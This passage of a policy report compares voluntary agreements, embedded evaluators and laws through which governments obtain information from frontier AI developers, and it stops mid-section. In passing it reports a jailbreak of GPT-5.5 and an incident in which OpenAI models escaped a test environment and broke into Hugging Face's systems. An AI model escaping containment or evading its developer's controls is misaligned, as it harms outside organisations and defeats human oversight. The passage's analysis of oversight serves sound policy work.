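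UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model either, so it has to negotiate, whereas the European Commission can make binding requests. AISI has done surprisingly well. In April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview mostly to American organisations, AISI had access and the US government's own cyber defence agency, CISA, reportedly did not, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were being left behind. A government with no legal claim can get a model early if the developer values its expertise, but other governments can't count on the same access.

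The weakness of the British arrangement became clear the same month. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version before its release. The safeguards may have been fine, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. An agreement should therefore give assessors time to test the version that customers will get, and to test it again after any major repair.

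The two institutes differ most in what they publish. AISI publishes detailed results, including awkward ones. By one account, the Trump administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on models.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that added a second route into the government, alongside CAISI's agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the following process with other agencies.

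1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company.
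4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30-day window comes before the partners get the model, not before public release as news reports often said, so the public may have to wait longer. A more serious problem for a standing assessment is that the window depends on a planned release, so it misses models that a company builds only for its own researchers. The threshold also covers only cyber ability, so the order would give officials no particular reason to look at a model that was outstanding at virology or at automating AI research.

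The Congressional Research Service also noted that thirty days may not be enough to identify the risks and that the order provided no new money. It added that the agencies would hold a lot of sensitive information about models and vulnerabilities in one place, which would make them an attractive target for hackers. A company could reasonably cite that risk as a reason to share less.

### The unpublished framework

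Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August, and the White House decided to keep it confidential. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from CBS News, reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

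A columnist at Semafor partly defended the secrecy. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a reliable safety test from the public. In his view, the review is useful because it gives officials advance notice of what is coming. That could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway. A separate argument for classifying the test questions is that a developer that knew them could train its model to score above or below the threshold.

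These are good reasons to hide the questions and some of the results, but not the rules. If the tests are as immature as the columnist believes, outside criticism would probably improve them. AISI disclosed that a configuration error had made its Zero Energy range easier, so readers could adjust their view of the result, which they can't do for a benchmark whose design is secret.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She points to export controls on encryption, where the government kept its assessment methods secret but published thresholds such as key lengths, so developers could work out whether the rules applied to their products. She wants the same approach for AI, along with a maximum review period, written reasons, a right of appeal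 and criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access. About 100 organisations had such access by August, and no one had published how they were selected.

De Mooy would also require yearly public statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. This seems the strongest part of the critics' case. Public embarrassment is one of the few ways a voluntary scheme can hold a reluctant company to its word, and a company can decline without facing it if outsiders can't tell who took part.

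However, the scheme was not entirely voluntary in spirit. According to De Mooy, the government used an export control order that summer to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Companies may well have concluded that cooperating was better for them than resisting. But that kind of pressure works best on a company with a product to sell, and it is a poor way to collect the same figures from five companies every quarter.

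### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team to check those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the safeguards work. An independent board committee should oversee the process and receive the reports.

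The reports go no further than the board. The Accord gives officials no right to read them, test a model or question an auditor, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged that the government might later write these measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Accord may still help the government, because a company would find it hard to call an outside audit impossible after its chief executive had promised one in front of the President.

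The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to carry out the Accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. Such a body could settle common definitions faster than Congress would, but it could also choose ones that suit its members.

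The Accord and the testing agreements don't cover the same companies.

| Company | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Signed the Accord | Position on embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Committed; METR started in October |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Committed; limited pilots agreed in November |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | General support from Elon Musk |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Outside auditor or evaluator promised in the Accord |
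| Microsoft | Yes | No | General support from Satya Nadella |
| Meta | No | Yes | Outside auditor or evaluator promised in the Accord |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Outside auditor or evaluator promised in the Accord |

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access close to that of its own risk staff. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 did much to popularize the idea. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a test of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

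*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. It also recommends that evaluators see what employees doing similar work can see. If they ask for more, the company should provide it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

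The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would read each report before publication and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the recommendations, and the evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the board. Concerns would go to a government body only if they were particularly serious or unresolved and the company's own governance had failed to deal with them.

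Companies worry that evaluators working in their offices will learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may overhear conversations or see work outside their remit. They suggest company-owned laptops, logs of what evaluators open, separate rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. Working on site also avoids sending credentials and sensitive files over the internet. A company that cares about secrecy could therefore reasonably prefer hosting six people in a locked room to giving a large outside team remote access.

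Anthropic has gone furthest in granting access by agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access model architecture, legally privileged information or customer data. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what they cover.

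Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A government that relies on one of these reports should state which tier the evaluator had, because readers could easily assume that any "independent evaluator" worked on METR's terms.

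Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine human control, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour), and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

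These projects are useful but don't yet fulfill the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that Altman has still not met his commitment. OpenAI presents the pilots as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned its pledge.

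| Term | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | Pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to comparable staff | Roughly equal to risk staff, with three exclusions | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Redaction | Narrow, never to hide bad news | Narrow, and open to public challenge | Non-public information; evaluators can explain the effect |
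| Unreleased models | Included | Within the access of risk staff | Transluce can test at least one but can't publish the results |

### What agreements have achieved

Agreements can work quickly. Anthropic gave METR access 33 days after Amodei's commitment, whereas Hawley's bill has been in committee since September 2025. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI within weeks, which no government had the staff or the legal power to do.

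Companies also voluntarily share things they might fight in court to withhold. They give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, which they would not sell to the public, and they have let METR attack their internal defences. Evaluators who already know the staff and systems can ask better questions and follow up on a strange answer the same day. This would be harder if companies expected a fine for every fault, because they would probably answer through their lawyers.

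Early access also lets assessors find flaws before release, when the developer can still fix them easily. They can also describe the next generation of models to officials in time for them to prepare. Assessors would be foolish to give up these benefits, even if they later gained legal powers.

### How agreements fail

Developers can refuse to take part, especially foreign companies, which have no agreement with CAISI. Assessors can still test their models once the weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes three evaluations done without company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. But assessors then have only the released model, and no evidence about what happened before its release.

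Access can also be too limited for the job. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In the new pilot, Apollo will be able to speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may have innocent reasons for this, such as protecting unrelated projects, but Apollo may never speak to the employee with the most worrying account.

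Disputes over publication are the best documented problem. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic also made heavy redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These suggest how much a company may want to remove from a report on its own rate of progress, but they don't prove that the terms of the new embedded programme will fail, because Anthropic arranged METR's assessment earlier and separately.

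Under OpenAI's rules on interviews, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block the publication of testimony that nobody else can confirm. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

These limits on publication would matter less if government assessors could read the full findings in confidence. But the full version of Transluce's report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't mention a copy for any government. Companies could provide for a government copy in their agreements without a new law.

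A developer can also leave an agreement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would undo the promise of editorial control, since the company could stop a damaging report by ending the assessment. An agreement could instead require several months' notice and let evaluators publish what they had already found.

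A company's withdrawal would distort a time series even if every remaining company cooperated fully. Suppose five developers report that AI does 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60% of their research, an average of 30%. The last company then withdraws, and the share at each of the others rises by four percentage points. The published average falls to 26.5%, although all four remaining developers have automated more of their work. Assessors can avoid this error by comparing only companies that appear in both editions, but they would still lose data on the company that had automated the most research, which is the one that matters most.

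Companies also choose their own evaluators. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by accepting no payment for its assessments, but it still depends on developers inviting it back.

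Finally, a voluntary system can penalise the most open companies, because an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The risk is more immediate for OpenAI, which California sued in November over the Hugging Face incident and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of other losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A competitor that never let evaluators in would have fewer evaluation documents for a court to demand. A rule covering every developer would remove this advantage.

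## Getting access by law

A legislature can require data from every frontier developer, including those that would never voluntarily give an evaluator access. A scheduled reporting duty requires companies to send specified information at fixed intervals or after specified events. A demand power lets an official decide what to ask for and when.

Scheduled reporting duties are the better way to follow a trend. If five developers answer the same question every quarter, assessors can compare the companies with one another and with their own earlier answers, and no company can complain of being singled out. But legislators have to guess which questions will matter. A reporting law written in 2022 would probably have covered training data and offensive output, but not how many hours AI agents work unsupervised.

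Demand powers let officials ask questions that nobody foresaw. After the Hugging Face incident, an official with such a power could have asked OpenAI how many agents took part and what its monitors had recorded. The answers might have explained that event, but they wouldn't have shown whether such events were becoming more common. A standing assessment needs both demand powers and regular reporting requirements, because officials may see a change in the quarterly figures that they can explain only by demanding more information.

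### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States nearly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer questions about training, security and safety tests.

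President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, mentions the order only as rescinded. The quarterly reports would have suited a standing assessment well, especially because they covered plans, so officials would have learned about a model before its training began. But a later president can revoke a duty that rests only on an executive order.

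### What California collects

Bommasani and colleagues, whose study Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check their claims. California followed much of this advice in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Before releasing a model, all developers covered by the law must also publish a transparency report that summarizes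 their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

The information most relevant to the gap catalogue goes to the state in confidence. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due quarterly by default, but according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a company can set "another reasonable schedule" instead. The law also doesn't prescribe a set of figures, so two companies could report on different dates, about different risks, in different formats.

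An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An honest mistake in a summary may therefore carry no penalty.

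Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to cases that cause harm, so the law doesn't provide much of the near-miss data listed in the catalogue. It does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

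From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but the report will not cover the internal-use summaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the incident reports that companies file from the state's public records law. Because there are so few large developers, describing one serious cyber incident in any depth would probably identify the company, so officials may have to leave out the details that others could learn from.

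It is unclear how much the state can verify of what companies claim. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study of how to implement the law, that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to do so, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism seems right about routine checks, since companies provide summaries but keep the underlying evaluation data. Singer and colleagues partly concede this by concluding that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

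The study's more useful argument is that choices made now, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. The emergency office could, for example, offer a common template for internal-use summaries before each company settles on its own format. The study is sympathetic to the law. Singer was also a lead writer of the report that the law's approach came from, and contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic and the emergency office.

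### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws, which all require large developers to publish frameworks and frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois give companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

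Both laws also require large developers to file information about their ownership and business operations with state agencies and keep it current. In New York, the filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They don't cover what AI can do, but they help officials know which companies to ask.

Illinois adds independent audits of large developers. An auditor can read records that a company would not put in a summary, so audits are the strongest check in any of the three state laws. But if auditors mainly judge whether each company has followed its own framework, two companies with very different standards could both pass. The Illinois law also has no licensing system for auditors.

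A federal assessor shouldn't build a time series on state filings alone. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws of this kind for three years, and another bill could include a similar provision.

### How the European Commission demands answers

The EU's AI Act gives companies standing duties to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to report serious incidents. The Act's main advantage for an assessor is that the Commission can demand more than these duties require, through a four-step procedure.

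1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI developers, can open a "structured dialogue" with a company. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A panel of independent scientists can also ask it to send a request when the panel needs information for its own tasks.
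3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information from step 2 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Independent experts can do the testing.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to a model. It must first hear the company's side, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

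The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in roughly every 26 minutes.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can request its weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they tested. On paper, this goes further than METR's terms at Anthropic, which exclude the model's architecture.

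The regulation is also stricter about who does the testing. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, so Accenture, for example, would have to explain its joint business group with Anthropic.

However, most of this access is to a model, and many of the gaps in the catalogue concern the company that develops it. The Commission can interview staff and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes no such inspections for the underlying models. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether it applies to a model that a company never offers to anyone.

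### The first requests, in August 2026

Without these powers, the Commission had recently depended on developers to give it access voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026) had already covered the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

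The requests came in two sets. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some news reports wrongly gave the impression that this second group also had to explain its safety practices. The second group's answers about copyright would be little use in assessing dangerous capabilities.

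It seems safest to treat the August requests as binding, because Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows fines if they don't. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that a reply was optional, as it is for simple requests about some other AI systems.

In October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named the companies that received its requests, and a request did not in itself mean that a company had broken the law. The public therefore knew that companies had replied, but not what the replies contained.

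These requests are unlikely to become a regular series. The Commission's note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This is a sensible way to regulate, but the most cooperative companies may never have to answer a standard set of questions in writing.

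### The Federal Trade Commission's two kinds of order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, already has a power that would suit a standing assessment. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order almost any company to file annual or special reports, even if it does not suspect the company of wrongdoing.

In January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships, including how these affected decisions about new products. The companies had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published their findings about a year later. That is slow for AI, but the inquiry shows that the FTC can compel rival developers to answer related questions and then tell the public what it learned.

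The FTC's 2026 inquiry does not appear to use its section 6(b) power. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These demands are subpoenas for investigating possible violations, whereas the FTC can use section 6(b) orders for a general study.

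Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. It may eventually have better incident records than any other American agency, but it is collecting them for a possible case against the companies.

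### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who answers | What and when | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal (never in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security and test results, every quarter | Commerce Department | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act | Nothing routine |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more from large ones | Incidents in 15 days; internal-use summaries, quarterly by default | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Frameworks, transparency reports, anonymised yearly report on incidents |
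| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more from large ones | Incidents in 72 hours; ownership filings | State agencies | $3 million for repeat violations | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; more from large ones | Incidents in 72 hours; ownership filings; independent audits | State agencies and auditors | $3 million for repeat violations | Frameworks and transparency reports |
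| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents, other information or model access, on request | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nothing routine |
| FTC special reports | Companies that the FTC selects | Written answers, when ordered | FTC | Court enforcement and daily fines | A study, without trade secrets |
| FTC investigative demands | Companies under investigation and third parties | Documents and testimony, when ordered | FTC | Court enforcement | Usually nothing unless a case follows |

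### Asking how much research AI did last quarter

The second entry in the gap catalogue is a good test of these regimes. Suppose an official wants to know what share of a developer's research was done by AI last quarter, using the common definition of the AI R&D automation share.

| Regime | Who could ask | Who would have to answer | Could officials publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Commerce Department, probably | Developers above the threshold | Generally not |
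| SB 53 | Nobody directly | Nobody | No, even if a company volunteers it in a summary |
| RAISE Act | State officials, perhaps, through a new rule | Large developers, if the rule stands | Depends on the rule |
| SB 315 | An auditor, if the company's framework relies on the figure | The company under audit | Only if the audit's findings become public |
| EU AI Act | Commission, to check compliance or help the scientific panel | Any provider that receives the request | Probably only in combined form |
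| FTC special reports | FTC | Every company it selects | Yes, without trade secrets |
| FTC investigative demands | FTC, if relevant to suspected deception | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only as part of a case |

California would not get the figure. Its law requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as certain kinds of death, injury or major property damage. A developer could let AI take over most of its research without treating that as a catastrophic risk. If it did discuss automation in a summary, the emergency office would have to keep the figure confidential.

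New York has a better chance of getting a figure on automated research because officials there can make rules to implement the RAISE Act. A rule requiring the figure would need some connection to the duties already in the law, and a company could challenge it in court. Illinois auditors might see the figure at a company like Anthropic, which uses warning thresholds for automated research, but not at a company whose framework doesn't cover the subject.

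The Commission could argue that it needs the figure because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If AI does half of a company's research, officials have good reason to ask whether the company's risk assessments are keeping up. A model evaluation under Article 92 would be much less useful, because testing a model can't show how much work it did last quarter.

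The FTC's special reports are the best legal route. The agency could give every major American developer the same definition, demand answers within 45 days and publish a combined result. Federal agencies normally need White House clearance to ask ten or more companies identical questions, but there are fewer than ten American frontier developers. The FTC has little expertise in measuring AI research, so CAISI would have to help write the questions and interpret the answers.

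Even then, the companies would be assessing their own work, and nobody would be checking a sample of the work records. The FTC would also have to issue new orders to update the figures. Special reports are therefore a good way to get a first reading before Congress passes anything, but an awkward basis for a quarterly series.

### Whether enforcement data can feed a general report

A regulator may obtain the figure it needs for a standing assessment but have no authority to include it. How serious this is depends on the purpose for which the law allowed officials to request the figure.

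The problem is clearest in Article 91. Suppose the Commission asked every developer for its automation share to make a chart for a yearly report. A company would have a good case that the chart had nothing to do with assessing its compliance. If the Commission instead obtained the figure during a genuine compliance check, it could use it to decide what to investigate next. But the Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, protects trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. Recital 167, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends the duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the law.

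The scientific panel offers a way around part of this problem. Its tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks and helping to develop ways of testing models, which is close to what a standing assessment does. A request on the panel's behalf must be necessary and proportionate for those tasks, and this test does not mention compliance. Article 91 says that the tasks are in Article 68(2), but Article 92 treats that provision as a list of criteria for choosing experts, which may give a company grounds to challenge a request. The Commission can also decline to send the request, and the confidentiality rules still apply to the answers. Even so, a yearly panel report on systemic risk is probably the nearest thing to a standing assessment that current EU law could support.

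Purpose is less of an obstacle in California. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and a general report would fit that purpose well. But California collects too little comparable data and has promised to keep the most relevant part secret.

In the United States, the problem fully applies to the FTC's current investigation, because the agency is gathering evidence for a possible case and generally has to protect what it receives. Special reports, by contrast, are meant for studying an industry. But the FTC says that its findings can also inform "future Commission actions", so a developer that fears a lawsuit may give the narrowest answers it can defend.

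Legislators could deal with both problems in a few sentences:

*The assessors may require a frontier developer to supply information for the assessment, whether or not they suspect a violation. They may also use, in combined form, information that developers have supplied to other agencies. No agency may use information supplied only for the assessment as evidence against the developer, except to prove that an answer was false.*

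The last sentence could slow enforcement. If the assessors discovered a serious violation, a regulator would have to gather its own evidence before it could impose a fine, which could take months. The assessors could still warn the regulator, and notify the President and Congress of an urgent danger. The protection seems worth the delay, because a quarterly series depends on candid answers in all the quarters when nothing has gone wrong.

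### Objections on cost, secrecy and misuse

Companies complain about the burden of reporting, sometimes rightly. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that SB 53 makes large developers file summaries even when nothing has changed. It warns that companies may comply as a formality, without improving anyone's understanding of risk. That could easily happen with written summaries, because lawyers can reuse last quarter's text.

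This is a better argument for changing the questions than for dropping the duty. A return of ten figures is harder to recycle than ten pages of prose, and a figure that stays the same for a quarter is still informative. The cost to developers is also modest. If a developer employed ten people at $400,000 each solely to answer the assessors, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue if it only just counts as large.

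The complaint about overlapping laws is more reasonable. A developer might have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, within 15 days in California, and under separate EU requirements, with different definitions of a reportable incident. Governments could fix much of this by accepting a common form, which would help assessors at least as much as companies.

Governments also have to pay people to read the answers, so a government that can't afford enough analysts should ask fewer questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

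The worry about trade secrets is more serious. Mondaq's *How to keep trade secrets secret when regulators expect AI transparency* warns that regulators may lose source code and other secrets through hacking, human error or poor security. A company can't undo such a leak, and compensation may come years too late. This is a strong reason not to copy model weights or source code onto government computers, but most of the catalogue's figures require neither weights nor code. Assessors can read the sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only totals.

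The Commission can switch off logging, which stops a developer from seeing which weaknesses the officials are testing and preparing its model for them. But the developer also loses a way of finding out whether somebody in the evaluation team has stolen something. An independent organisation could perhaps keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

*Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that companies can use trade-secret claims to obstruct regulators under the AI Act. The argument seems more persuasive about publication than about access, since Article 91 contains no exemption for trade secrets. The 2026 implementing regulation also addresses some of the criticism. When the Commission is considering a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, and treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. It can also release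 a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. A standing assessment would need similar rules outside fine proceedings.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government could abuse the power. Officials might send burdensome demands to a company that had criticised the President and leave its rivals alone, or use what they learned to help a favoured competitor. The summer's shutdown of Anthropic's models makes this concern plausible.

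The FTC inquiry shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge an official's motives. The agency sent its first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which is reason enough to investigate. But the chief executives of both companies had just called for slower AI development, in the same month that the President described warnings about AI as a "HOAX". The investigation began in the summer, before those calls, which counts against a political motive. Companies and voters could judge the agency's motives more easily if it had published its criteria for choosing whom to question.

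Scheduled duties leave much less room for this kind of abuse, because every developer above the threshold answers the same questions on the same date. Demand powers need more safeguards, and those De Mooy wants for model reviews, such as written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics, would suit them too. An appeal could delay an urgent answer by months, so the developer should have to preserve its records in the meantime and hand over the parts it doesn't dispute.

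## How financial and energy agencies obtained data from firms

US law already lets an official body demand data from private companies purely to assess a risk. Congress created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury in 2010 because regulators had entered the 2008 financial crisis knowing little about how much some firms were borrowing from one another. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which dates from the oil shocks of the 1970s, collects figures on fuel and electricity. Like the assessors of frontier AI, both agencies needed information that companies would have preferred to keep to themselves.

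### What the financial office can demand

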